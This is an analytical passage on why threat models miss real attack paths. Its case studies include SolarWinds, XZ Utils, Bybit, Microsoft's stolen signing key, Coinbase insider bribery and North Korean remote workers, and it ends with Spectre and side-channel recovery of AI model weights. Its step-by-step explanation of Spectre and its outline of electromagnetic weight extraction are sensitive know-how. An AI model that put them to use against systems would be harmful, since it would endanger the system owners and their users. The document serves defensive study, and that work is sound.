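The intruders could choose whom to attack because SUNBURST reported back to them. It lay dormant for up to two weeks, then collected information about the machine and waited for instructions (Hamer, Hines and colleagues, 2025, *Closing the Chain*). By March, according to Krebs on Security (2020), the intruders would have had a good idea which customers were worth pursuing. They installed further malware on the networks they chose, and investigators found it in places including the US Commerce, Energy, Treasury and Justice departments (Krebs on Security, 2021).

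The intruders then forged logins at some of the victims. Many organisations have employees log in once, at a central server, which issues a token that other services accept as proof of identity. The token is a short signed statement of who the user is. Nissen, Clancy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Beyond SolarWinds* that the intruders obtained administrator accounts or the certificates for signing tokens, which let them forge a token for any user, including a highly privileged one. Services such as Microsoft Office 365 accepted the forged tokens without requiring a second factor, because a valid token means that the user has already logged in.

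The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the campaign in December 2020. Knake's *Most Tools Failed to Detect the SolarWinds Malware* credits a system administrator who looked into a failed attempt to add a device for two-factor login. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December.

The US Trustee Program, a government office, and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had separately told SolarWinds about suspicious activity earlier in 2020. SolarWinds has acknowledged two customer reports that it now thinks may have been related to the attack. It investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies, but they did not find the cause. Palo Alto Networks had stopped the attack on its own network and protected its customers, though it did not realise how large the campaign was. Knake criticises Palo Alto Networks for not sharing its findings more widely,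 since a single detection could have exposed the whole operation months earlier.

### What was public before 2020

Each of these steps had already been described publicly. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to the programs it compiles. *An Integrity–Focused Threat Model for Software Development Pipelines* (Reichert and Obelheiro, 2022) reviews Thompson's attack and more than 25 attacks on the systems that build and deliver software. In the XcodeGhost case of 2015, a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps.

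The closest precedent is the compromise of Webmin, a tool for managing servers. Intruders broke into a build server, altered a file in its local copy of the source code and kept the file's old modification time. Some releases used that copy instead of the repository, so users received the altered version. The compromise became public in August 2019, about six months before the intruders at SolarWinds had SUNSPOT working.

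Compromised software updates were even better known. In 2017, the destructive NotPetya malware spread through updates to an accounting program. That year, intruders also inserted malicious code into CCleaner, a PC cleanup tool, before its maker signed it, and more than two million users received the infected version. CrowdStrike's *Protecting the Software Supply Chain* reports that the code seemed to target particular groups in the technology sector. The attack therefore combined a valid signature, wide distribution and a small number of intended victims, as SolarWinds did three years later.

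Forging tokens was also a known technique. CyberArk, a security company, described it in 2017 and called it "Golden SAML", after SAML, the standard that defines the tokens.

The US standards agency, NIST, had also issued long guidance on supply chains, numbered 800-161, in 2015. But Nissen and colleagues point out that several sets of government rules exempted makers of off-the-shelf software. For example, the Defense Department's certification scheme covered every supplier except those selling only standard commercial products. Orion was such a product, so a buyer could follow these rules without asking how SolarWinds protected its build server.

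### What SolarWinds had modelled

Much of the public evidence about SolarWinds' own threat modelling comes from a lawsuit that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed against the company and its head of security in October 2023 and later dropped. The SEC, which regulates US financial markets, alleged that they had misled investors about security.

The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) quotes internal SolarWinds documents about threat modelling. In May 2018 an engineering manager wrote that the company was "just barely beginning to understand" how its teams would do it. A July 2019 review of several products for companies that manage other firms' networks found that only one team did any threat modelling, and a December review of another product from the same unit found none.

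The complaint's evidence is thinner on Orion, which was not one of these products. In June 2020 an engineer asked whether one Orion component, the Orion Improvement Program, went through the company's secure development process, which was supposed to include threat modelling. A colleague replied that he didn't believe it did, but that it should.

One side selected these documents, and no trial tested them. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, partly because the SEC had relied on hindsight in criticising what the company disclosed after the attack. Tannenbaum and Rudawski report that the SEC then conceded that SolarWinds had carried out many of the practices it advertised, including penetration tests and security assessments of its products. The concessions they list do not include threat modelling. The SEC dropped the rest of the case on 20 November 2025. The official notice,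 SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes this to the agency's discretion, so it does not establish which side's account of the facts is correct.

Even a careful threat model of Orion might have left out SUNSPOT's path. A model made during product development usually describes the finished product in use, such as who can log in to Orion and what they can change. The build server is not part of that product, so SolarWinds would have needed a separate diagram of how it made Orion, and the complaint does not mention one.

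SolarWinds knew by November 2019 that its updates could be used to spread malicious software. That month an outside researcher warned the company in writing that a password for its update server, "solarwinds123", was publicly visible online and that any hacker could use it to upload a malicious program. The intruders took another route, and changing the password would not have stopped them because they were already in the development environment. The researcher had warned about malicious updates in general, but not about tampering during the build.

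### What customers could have modelled

If a SolarWinds customer's analysts used STRIDE and drew SolarWinds as an outside party, the checklist would have prompted them to consider only spoofing (whether someone could pose as SolarWinds) and repudiation (whether SolarWinds could deny having sent an update). Signed updates protect well against both, so the analysts could have finished reviewing the supplier without considering whether a genuine SolarWinds update might contain malware.

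An analyst using STRIDE can avoid this mistake. The Orion server inside the customer's network is a process, and all six categories apply to a process. An analyst who asked how someone might tamper with that server could have thought of its updates. However, the customer had probably bought Orion to monitor other machines, so an analyst could easily treat it as part of the defences.

The public accounts include no pre-attack threat model from SolarWinds or any customer, so the last two columns of this table are inferences from the evidence above.

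| Step | Public precedent | SolarWinds' model | Customers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering SolarWinds' network | Yes, for all three suspected routes | Probably listed in general terms | Probably absent |
| Changing code during the build | Yes (XcodeGhost, Webmin) | Probably absent | Probably absent |
| Sending a signed, malicious update | Yes (CCleaner) | Listed in general terms by November 2019 | Absent, or listed in general terms |
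| Picking a few victims from many recipients | Yes (CCleaner) | Probably absent | Probably absent |
| Forging login tokens | Yes (2017) | Outside its scope, as it happened at customers | Probably absent, or listed in general terms |

The row on picking victims matters because the intruders left almost all recipients of the malicious update alone, which gave those recipients little to notice. This weakens a common reason for trusting popular software, the assumption that one of its thousands of users would soon notice a malicious update.

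### Novel attack or familiar weakness

SolarWinds described SUNSPOT as "highly sophisticated and novel" and the attack as apparently one of the most complex in history. If so, leaving it out of a threat model would be understandable. Nissen and colleagues at MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains ATT&CK, disagreed, writing in March 2021 that such attacks "should not be a surprise". In their view, the attack confirmed serious weaknesses that were already well known.

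SolarWinds faced lawsuits and worried customers, so it had good reason to stress how hard the attack was to foresee. MITRE also had an interest in its version, because it had already called for a national centre for supply-chain intelligence and the attack strengthened its case. Nissen and colleagues wrote with hindsight, but the precedents of NotPetya, CCleaner, Webmin and the work on forged tokens all came before the first infected release.

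MITRE has the better argument about the kind of attack. In 2019, a competent team could have listed "a trusted supplier sends us a signed, malicious update" as a threat, and a software maker could have added "someone changes our code on the build server". SolarWinds is more persuasive about the details, because nothing suggests that anyone outside the attackers' group had described a program that replaces one of Orion's files during compilation and then restores the original.

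But a defender did not need that much detail. SolarWinds knew where its build server was and could have compared the finished program with one built separately from the same source code. It now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and compares the results, so an intruder has to make the same change in all three. This defence would work against many programs besides SUNSPOT, so the company could have adopted it after Webmin without foreseeing exactly what SUNSPOT would do.

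### Three tasks missing from ten frameworks

Hamer and colleagues tested security guidance more systematically, by asking whether a software maker that did everything in ten well-known frameworks would have covered the defences relevant to SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils. Log4j is a free logging library to which a volunteer accidentally added a serious flaw in 2013. XZ Utils is a free compression program whose maintainer turned out to be an attacker.

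Hamer and colleagues started with 262 public reports on the three cases and kept 106. From these they extracted 529 separate attacker actions and matched them to techniques in ATT&CK. The SolarWinds intruders used 94 techniques, compared with 34 in the Log4j attacks and 35 in the XZ Utils case. For the defences, they used an existing list of 73 tasks that combines the ten frameworks.

They then decided which tasks help against which techniques. They gathered candidate pairs using four methods: following published cross-references between frameworks, asking a language model, using the defences listed in ATT&CK, and reading the recommendations in the 106 reports. They accepted a pair if three of the four methods produced it, which left 235 of 4,366 pairs.

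A framework's completeness is the share of useful tasks that it includes, much like recall for a threat model.

| Framework | SolarWinds | Log4j | XZ Utils |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST 800-161 | 68% | 71% | 69% |
| NIST's Secure Software Development Framework | 51% | 53% | 59% |
| SLSA, an industry framework for protecting builds | 8% | 9% | 7% |
| All ten combined | 92% | 91% | 90% |

The combined list included 34 of the 37 tasks that would have been useful against the SolarWinds attack. The same three were missing in every case: supporting the open-source projects a company relies on, for instance with money or paid staff; automatically scanning every environment, including the build environment, for malicious code and unexpected changes; and arranging partnerships for sharing information and responding to attacks.

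The frameworks' completeness of 92 per cent is weak evidence of foresight, although it is much higher than the students' recall of 36 per cent in the STRIDE experiment. Several of the ten frameworks appeared or changed after SolarWinds, so the people who wrote those versions already knew about the attack. Hamer and colleagues group the Secure Software Development Framework, for example, with a presidential order from May 2021. They also note that earlier research had recommended all three tasks missing from the frameworks.

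The scores also don't measure how well the tasks work. A task counts as useful if it helps against even one of the techniques, whether or not it would have stopped the intrusion. For example, a company could have added the missing scanning task and still found nothing. Knake thinks the SolarWinds intruders had tested their malware against all the major products for detecting attacks on computers and knew which ones they could evade or turn off. Better partnerships, though, might have helped when Palo Alto Networks blocked the attack without understanding its scale.

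Hamer and colleagues chose three famous cases, one for each main kind of supply-chain attack, and relied on published accounts of them. Matching tasks to techniques also involves judgement. In a trial of 150 pairs, the answers from the language model they chose matched those of two researchers 82 per cent of the time. Hamer and colleagues are surely right to conclude that products could still be vulnerable after a company adopted every task, but their figures cannot show how vulnerable they would be.

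The tasks that helped against the most attack techniques were limiting each person's access to what their job requires, monitoring systems, and controlling traffic at the network's edge, none of which is specific to suppliers.

### A maintainer who was the attacker

In the XZ Utils case, the attackers did not have to break into the supplier. Many versions of Linux include XZ Utils, but one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and began contributing useful changes. For months, Collin also received messages from other accounts, probably run by the same attackers, pressing him to accept Jia Tan as a maintainer. By June 2022 Collin had said that a change in who maintained the program was under way.

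In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor hidden in two files that looked like test data. On certain systems it would have let the attackers run commands through the program that handles remote logins. Jia Tan released an improved version in March. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, investigated because the backdoor affected performance, and published his findings before the attackers had exploited any systems.

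The usual checks on a supplier, such as two-factor login and code signing, would not have helped much. Jia Tan was a real maintainer using their own account, so these checks would only have confirmed who released the code. A threat model that assumed maintainers are trustworthy would have wrongly excluded this attack path.

The general danger was public before the XZ Utils backdoor appeared. Nissen and colleagues had pointed out in 2021 that an insider could have put the SolarWinds attackers' code into Orion. Reichert and Obelheiro describe an earlier threat model of software supply chains with 30 social threats. But ATT&CK had no technique that fitted the campaign to pressure Collin, the XZ Utils maintainer, so Hamer and colleagues had to create one. Their work documents a gap in a public catalogue rather than in any organisation's threat model.

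A company using Linux could have listed "malicious maintainer" as a threat and still not known to look at XZ Utils among the free software it ran. Some Linux distributors limited the damage without needing to know this, because they release new versions in stages. Fewer systems had therefore received the infected versions when Freund reported the backdoor.

### The Bybit theft and a claim made afterwards

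On 21 February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required several people to approve each transfer, which they did on a web page provided by another company, Safe. The attackers compromised that page, so the signers saw what looked like routine transactions but approved a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet. The signers' hardware devices did not show enough detail to reveal the difference.

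The wallet's rule was a typical AND step, because a thief should have had to deceive or bribe several signers separately. But the signers all relied on the same page, so they could all fail together, like the control rods in the reactor study.

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* identifies four weaknesses that a threat model might have found. The signers probably used general-purpose computers and probably had no separate way to check a transaction, the wallet allowed a risky operation that could replace the wallet's code, and Bybit may not have separated its signing systems from the rest of its network. Trail of Bits is a security company that sells threat modelling, and it describes its services in the article. It wrote the article after the theft, when it knew which weaknesses to look for. According to a footnote, three of the four examples are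 extrapolated from outside and may not describe Bybit's practices accurately.

Part of Trail of Bits' argument is still sound. It cites two similar thefts from the preceding year, $230 million from WazirX and $50 million from Radiant Capital, so a threat model written in early 2025 could have included this kind of attack. Trail of Bits also gives advice specific enough to act on, which is to check each transaction on a separate computer without relying on Safe's page. That check would have exposed the false display no matter how the attackers had altered the page.

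The advice to use dedicated computers for signing is weaker, because a clean computer would still have loaded the compromised page. Although the article describes the compromise of Safe, none of its four findings is that Safe itself might be compromised. The article is mostly about the customer's side of the attack.

"Could have prevented" is also too strong. Before February 2025, Bybit would have needed a threat model that included the attack path, someone to take it seriously, and a working defence. The article is more cautious elsewhere, saying that a threat model "may have informed" Bybit of the weaknesses. Trail of Bits could make a stronger case with threat models it wrote for clients before they were attacked, but it says most clients decline to publish them.

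### Why threat models leave out suppliers

The edge of the organisation is a natural place for a diagram to stop, because the analysts know their own machines, have the authority to change them and can ask the people who run them. Beyond that edge, they draw the supplier as a box and record the assumption that it is trustworthy. The CORAL team did much the same with the company that hosted its client's application.

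Even a team that wants to model a supplier's weaknesses usually cannot. In an Orion customer's attack tree, "SolarWinds sends us a malicious update" is a single leaf, but for SolarWinds it is the goal at the top of a separate tree, with branches for its build server, passwords and staff. The customer needs that tree to judge how likely the leaf is, but usually gets a public statement and answers to a questionnaire. According to an internal SolarWinds presentation quoted by the SEC, customers who ran its software on their own premises often wanted only yes-or-no answers.

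The supplier's attack tree has the same gap. One of the three ways the intruders may have entered SolarWinds was through a flaw in another company's product, which would have been a single leaf in SolarWinds' own tree.

Each supplier can also look too safe to bother with. Suppose a company runs 50 products that install their own updates, and each has a 1 in 500 chance per year of delivering a malicious one. A team that looks at them one at a time might reasonably dismiss every one. But the branches are joined by OR, and if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − (499/500)⁵⁰, or about 10 per cent a year. (The numbers are invented.)

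Nissen and colleagues recommend spreading important functions over several suppliers, so that no single product can expose everything. Each added supplier also adds branches to the attack tree, so this helps only if the company restricts what each product can do. Otherwise an intruder has more suppliers to choose from, and any of them may lead to the same data.

A customer can plan for a supplier compromise without seeing the supplier's attack tree by assuming that the product is already compromised and asking what it could do next. For Orion, the answer would have included contacting an outside server. Blocking that contact was enough to keep SUNBURST from working, so customers whose Orion servers had no internet access were safe from it, even if they had never considered SolarWinds' build process.

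That approach has a drawback, since a product may need the access that makes it dangerous. Delaying updates until others have tried them gives people like Freund time to find a backdoor, but it also leaves known flaws open for longer, and intruders use those far more often than poisoned updates. It therefore makes sense to apply both measures first to the few products that can read everything or control other machines, and to install urgent security fixes quickly even for those.

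## Stolen keys and insider routes in breach investigations

The SolarWinds intruders forged login tokens by taking over individual victims' signing systems. In 2023 another group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, forged them with a key stolen from Microsoft, which hosts email for governments and companies around the world. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts that studied serious incidents. The board links the group to China and concludes that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, but it could not establish how the group got the key.

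### An old key that opened government email

The stolen key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, such as personal Hotmail addresses. It let the group forge a login token for any user it covered. Because of a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, the key also gave the group access to almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, the email service that organisations use.

From May 2023 the group broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, along with 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

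Two safeguards should have made the key useless for this. The first was its planned retirement in March 2021. But Microsoft staff replaced consumer signing keys by hand, and they stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had no system to warn anyone that an old key was still active.

The other safeguard was the separation between consumer and business accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how it failed. In 2018 the company began publishing consumer and business keys in one shared list, for applications that serve both kinds of customer. These applications had to check both that a signature was genuine and that its key was the right kind for the account. Microsoft documented this requirement, but its code library made only the first check. When the email developers switched to the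 shared list in 2022, they assumed the library made both checks and didn't add the second.

In an attack tree, this route would be an AND node requiring three steps: getting a consumer signing key, finding that it still works, and getting business email to accept it. Anyone who trusted the retirement plan and the library would have marked the last two steps impossible. The missing check therefore looks like a path that was wrongly excluded. The old key is closer to a path that was listed but not defended, since Microsoft had planned to retire the key and knew that the company had stopped replacing keys. Both classifications are inferences, because neither Microsoft nor the board has published a threat model of the signing system.

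Other companies had taken the theft of signing keys seriously for years. The board reports that investigators connect Storm-0558 with the 2009 attacks on Google and other companies and the 2011 intrusion at RSA. After 2009, Google rebuilt its login system to rely as far as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them, so that it can reject a token it never issued. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. The board's criticism of Microsoft is open to hindsight bias because the board knew which safeguards had failed, but hindsight cannot explain why Microsoft's competitors had adopted their defences before the 2023 intrusion.

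### A theft nobody could trace

To find out how the key was stolen, Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who took the key when it was created to an attacker with a quantum computer able to break the encryption. For each one, a team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it. Nine months after the discovery, the teams were still working and Microsoft did not know how the theft had happened.

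However, it had published one in September 2023. According to that explanation, the signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump, a snapshot of the program's memory. Software meant to remove secrets from such snapshots left the key in, and a further check missed it. Staff who believed the file contained no secrets moved it from the isolated production network to a debugging area on the corporate network, where a scan for stray credentials also missed the key. Storm-0558 then found the file through an engineer's account.

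In March 2024 Microsoft corrected its account to say that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the company had realised this soon after publishing the original account but left it uncorrected for about six months. Microsoft's leading hypothesis remains that the key leaked into the debugging area. *Securing our future* (2025), a progress report on the company's security programme, still refers to methods "that we suspect the actor used".

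The compromise of the engineer's account is the best-supported part of the story. Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the account of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had bought the year before. Microsoft believes the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials and let the infected device connect. But Microsoft has no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the theft of the key.

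Missing records are much of the reason. The board recommends logging all access to signing keys and keeping the logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. For a key in use from 2016 to 2023, that means keeping the 2016 records until at least 2025. Microsoft's teams have been adopting a two-year minimum for security logs, which is an improvement but much shorter than the board recommends. In June 2023, two years of logs would have reached back only to the middle of the 2021 intrusion.

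If investigators don't know which path an intruder took, nobody can tell whether a threat model included it. Had Microsoft written a model in 2020 that listed all 46 routes, we still wouldn't know whether the group used one of them. A reviewer who scored that model in late 2023 would have relied on the crash-dump account and given credit for a leaf such as "key leaks in a crash dump", then had to withdraw the credit the following March.

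The same problem affects any average over several breaches. In a hypothetical example, a company explains seven of its ten breaches and finds that its model contained six of those seven paths. Its recall appears to be 6/7, or 86 per cent, but depending on the other three breaches, the true figure could be from 60 to 90 per cent. It is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because investigators try familiar explanations first, and a path that nobody has thought of is the most likely to stay unexplained. Microsoft began by assuming that Storm-0558 had used stolen passwords or compromised devices, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, following Microsoft's early advice, spent two days collecting victims' devices.

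Defenders can still protect the later steps. A database of issued tokens would have exposed the forgeries no matter how the group had obtained the key. After Microsoft disabled the key, the group almost immediately tried another route, phishing for the same mailboxes.

### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

Microsoft also investigated whether an insider had helped Storm-0558 and found no evidence of one. In other breaches insiders were the way in, though they did not resemble the employees that threat models usually describe. A company that holds customers' money might have this branch in its attack tree:

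- Malicious insider steals from the company or its customers, by any one of the following (OR)
  - A resentful administrator copies the customer database
  - A departing engineer keeps a working password
  - An employee with access to the wallets transfers the money

Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed a different kind of insider attack in May 2025. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), criminals offered cash to overseas support agents, and a small group of them copied customer records from their support tools. The records included names, addresses, phone numbers, images of identity documents, account balances and past transactions. The agents could not see passwords or move customers' money. The criminals used the records to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending them cryptocurrency, then demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet,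 which it refused to pay.

None of the three leaves in the example covers this. Guarding the wallets and the administrators' accounts would not have helped, because the agents' ordinary access was enough for the criminals and the customers made the final transfer themselves. Coinbase had hidden most digits of Social Security and bank account numbers from the agents, which limited the loss without anyone having to predict who would misuse the tools.

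A civil suit against TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employed some of the agents, alleges a larger conspiracy (Weiss, 2025, *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*). The plaintiffs' lawyers say that an employee in Indore, India, began stealing records in September 2024 and photographed up to 200 accounts on some days, and that the criminals paid $200 a picture. They also say that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that team leaders and operations managers took part. TaskUs says the claims have no merit and that it found only two employees who had stolen data. Coinbase has told regulators that the breach affected more than 69,000 customers.

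The right defence depends on which side is correct. A supervisor who reviewed how many records each agent opened might have caught the thieves if there were only two, but that check is unreliable if team leaders took part, because the supervisor was then one of the attackers. The usual defence against a bribery leaf in an attack tree is a rule that nobody can do serious damage alone. That rule also gives less protection when each person takes only a few records and recruits the next.

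### Remote workers under stolen identities

North Korean IT workers use stolen American identities to apply for remote jobs at US companies, and those who are hired are insiders from their first day. In announcing one facilitator's guilty plea, the Justice Department says the North Korean government has sent thousands of skilled workers around the world to earn money for its weapons programmes.

The employer posts a laptop to what it believes is its new employee's US address. The address is a "laptop farm", an ordinary house where an accomplice keeps the machines running. HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* describes two accomplices who installed remote desktop programs so the workers could control the laptops from abroad. The company therefore sees its own machine logging in from the expected country with the right credentials.

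Other accomplices supply stolen identities. The Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* describes a broker who sold identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 US companies. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes two men who helped place workers at more than 100 companies under at least 80 stolen identities, in a scheme that brought in over $5 million. CyberScoop reports 64 companies in a third case. Adding these totals may overcount the companies, since some may have hired workers through more than one scheme.

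The access came with the job, and for a programmer that may include source code, internal documents and the systems that run the company's product. An ordinary insider branch starts with a real employee who later turns against the company, so its defences are background checks at hiring, monitoring for signs of resentment, and closing accounts when people leave. But a background check on a stolen identity examines the record of the real, innocent person, and a worker who mainly wants the salary has a strong incentive to do the job well and no reason to seem resentful.

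### Why insider branches are thin

Schneier's 1999 attack tree for opening a safe already included bribery, and the example tree for the weights file has a leaf for it too. But insider branches usually stop at "bribe an employee", while the branches for outside attackers continue down to particular servers and flaws. No published threat model from Coinbase or the deceived employers shows why, so we have to infer the reasons from the cases and the methods.

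Technical methods such as attack graphs look for steps that break a rule, but a support agent who opens a customer's record is using the system as intended. This becomes an attack only if the agent then misuses the record, for example by photographing it with a phone, and no scanner collects data on that.

These attacks still leave traces. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, a letter to customers, reports that the company's monitoring detected the improper access, and security software can look for a remote desktop program on a company laptop. These traces are ambiguous on their own, because a busy agent opens many records and honest employees sometimes use remote desktop programs.

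The people involved may also be missing from the diagram. In its letter, Coinbase calls them "individuals performing services for Coinbase", which doesn't specify who employed them. If an analyst draws an outsourcing company as an outside party, STRIDE prompts only for spoofing and repudiation, and a genuine agent who sells records fits neither category well. Spoofing does describe what the North Korean workers did, but they deceived the people who hired them, and a diagram of the computer system seldom includes recruitment.

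Detailed insider branches are also awkward to write. A threat-modelling workshop brings together the people who build and run a system, and they would have to work out how one of those present could rob the company. Naming the night-shift administrator as a threat may seem like an accusation, which the general term "malicious insider" avoids. Managers may be reluctant to ask such questions of an outsourcing company they chose, and that company has little reason to raise them. If the allegations against TaskUs are true, some of the people best placed to describe how agents could steal records were themselves involved.

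Assumptions can also remove the whole branch at the start. This happened in Van Landuyt and Joosen's exercise, where time was limited, as it is at many companies.

### Routes that catalogues already list

Specialists in insider threats might object that only modellers who have not read the literature give these routes little coverage. The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University has collected insider cases for more than two decades. Its definition of an insider covers contractors and business partners as well as employees, and its cases include staff whom outside criminals recruited. In May 2022, the US State Department, Treasury and FBI jointly warned employers about North Korean IT workers and listed signs to look for. On this view, companies had the lists but failed to act on them.

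The objection is strong for the remote workers. According to CyberScoop, companies paid more than $250,000 to workers connected with one Tennessee laptop farm between July 2022 and August 2023. The payments began two months after the joint warning, and an employer who had read it could have required a meeting in person, confirmed the delivery address and blocked remote desktop programs. Companies that hired such workers later, after years of prosecutions and publicity, did not defend against a path that was at least publicly listed.

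The case is weaker for Coinbase. "Outsiders bribe a contractor" was in the catalogues, but a defender can't learn from that entry which tool to inspect or what to change in it. A useful entry would be something like "a support agent can open any customer's record without a request from that customer". A company could fix that by showing agents only the records of customers who have an open query. To turn the catalogue's entry into this one, someone has to study how the support tools work, and that is threat modelling. The Coinbase path was therefore probably listed only in general terms, although the company's own model might have been more detailed.

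Insider catalogues are most useful in a workshop if the organiser also brings the cases. Because the Coinbase bribes happened at another company, participants can discuss how the same bribes would have worked at their own without appearing to suspect each other.

### What one investigation can show

A good investigation can trace a single intrusion in much more detail than breach statistics can. In Verizon's or Mandiant's yearly figures, the theft of Microsoft's key would be one case, perhaps with an unknown entry route. The Cyber Safety Review Board interviewed 20 organisations and showed that an outage, a delayed software project and a mistaken belief about a code library had together made an old key so powerful. An analyst can look for the same conditions elsewhere, for example by asking which checks a development team assumes someone else's code performs.

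But published investigations are not a random sample of breaches, because somebody has to discover each breach, consider it serious enough to study, and publish the result. The Microsoft breach nearly went undiscovered. The State Department noticed it because the department had paid for a premium licence that included records of mailbox access, and its staff had written their own rule to search those records. Few if any of the other victims had bought the licence. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged could have been normal, but the staff investigated anyway. If they had not, the group might have gone on reading the emails, and the board would have had no breach to review.

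Legal documents are selective in another way. Prosecutors in the laptop-farm cases have to prove fraud, so their announcements count stolen identities, employers and wages. It is hard to estimate from those figures how many of the workers also copied data. The lawyers suing TaskUs want to show that the conspiracy was large, while the company wants to show the opposite.

Aviation has a better arrangement because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) routinely investigates civil aviation accidents, so its records can show how often a given failure occurs. *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (Greene, 2025) explains that the Cyber Safety Review Board was loosely modelled on the NTSB. However, the Microsoft review was only its third, and the new US administration dismissed its members in January 2025 (Vasquez, 2025).

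## Side channels found by researchers

Investigators can describe only the paths that an intruder used and somebody noticed. Security researchers find others by attacking their own equipment. Many of these paths depend on side channels, which leak information through physical or timing effects such as power use, memory access or traffic patterns.

Suppose an electronic lock checks a four-digit PIN one digit at a time, stops at the first wrong digit, and takes 0.01 seconds per digit. It rejects a PIN after 0.01 seconds if the first digit is wrong, and after 0.02 seconds if the first is right but the second is wrong. Someone who can time the rejections can try all ten first digits, keep the one that takes longest to be rejected, then move on to the next digit. This takes at most 40 tries, compared with up to 10,000 for guessing whole PINs.

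A data flow diagram of this lock would show a PIN going in and "open" or "refused" coming out. An analyst could check both flows and correctly conclude that neither lets anyone read the stored PIN. The length of the delay reveals the PIN, but the diagram omits it because nobody designed it to carry data. The same is true of a chip's power use, its radio emissions and any memory that two programs share. A tree drawn from the diagram will lack these paths unless the analyst already knows to add them.

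### Spectre and Meltdown

Researchers have used side channels to extract encryption keys since the late 1990s, so an analyst's attack tree in 2017 could well have had a leaf called "side channel". *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, January 2018) described a kind that hardly anyone had considered.

A fast processor may have to wait hundreds of clock cycles for a value to arrive from memory. To avoid wasting that time, it predicts how the next test in the program will turn out and continues on that basis. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results and returns to its earlier state, but it does not undo changes to the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Intel's mainstream processors had worked this way since the Pentium Pro of 1995. Designers assumed that wrong predictions did not affect security because the processor discarded their results.

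Spectre exploits this in a program that lets outsiders look up entries in a list and checks that each requested position is within the list before reading it.

1. The attacker requests many valid positions, so the processor comes to predict that the check will pass.
2. The attacker requests a position far beyond the end of the list, where a secret byte is stored. The processor runs ahead, reads the secret (say, 83) and loads entry 83 of a second table.
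3. The check fails and the processor discards the result, but entry 83 stays in the cache.
4. The attacker times how long it takes to read each entry of the second table. Entry 83 is the fast one, so the secret is 83.

An attacker who repeats this can read the victim's memory one byte at a time. Kocher and colleagues showed that the attack worked on chips from Intel, AMD, Samsung and Qualcomm, and that JavaScript code could use it to read data from the browser running the code. Meltdown, a related flaw in Intel processors, let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. The main patch for Meltdown did not stop Spectre.

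The vulnerable design had therefore been on sale for about 22 years. Nearly all threat models from that period probably lacked this path, though nobody has surveyed them. The chip designers probably excluded it wrongly, because they knew about the mistaken predictions and considered them harmless, while almost everyone else's models didn't include it at all. Any attack tree that marked a leaf "impossible" on the assumption that one program cannot read another's memory was wrong about that leaf, however carefully it was built.

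Researchers had already published the parts of this path, though, in attacks that timed the cache and attacks on the circuits that make the predictions. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, independently found some of the same results. So by 2017, specialists who looked for the path could find it, even though it had gone unnoticed for two decades.

### Recovering a model's weights

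When a chip multiplies an input by a weight and stores the result, some bits in its memory flip and give off a faint radio signal. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) used that signal to recover weights from two of Nvidia's Jetson devices, small computers for running AI inside other products. They placed a probe over the chip and recorded its emissions while it processed known inputs. They then calculated how many bits should flip for each possible value of a weight, and kept the value whose predicted flips best matched the recordings.

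Recording took ten days on one device and one day on the other, and each weight then took five or six minutes to calculate. The attacker must open the device and know the network's architecture. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

At six minutes per weight, one computer would need about 11,400 years to copy a billion weights. Splitting the work among 10,000 computers would cut that to about 14 months, but a trillion weights would still take them more than a thousand years. These estimates are rough because the six-minute figure comes from small networks on small chips, but they show how far the method was from copying a frontier model.

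In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that large models mostly run on, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. On average, they needed at most a few hundred thousand recordings, while the earlier attack needed millions.

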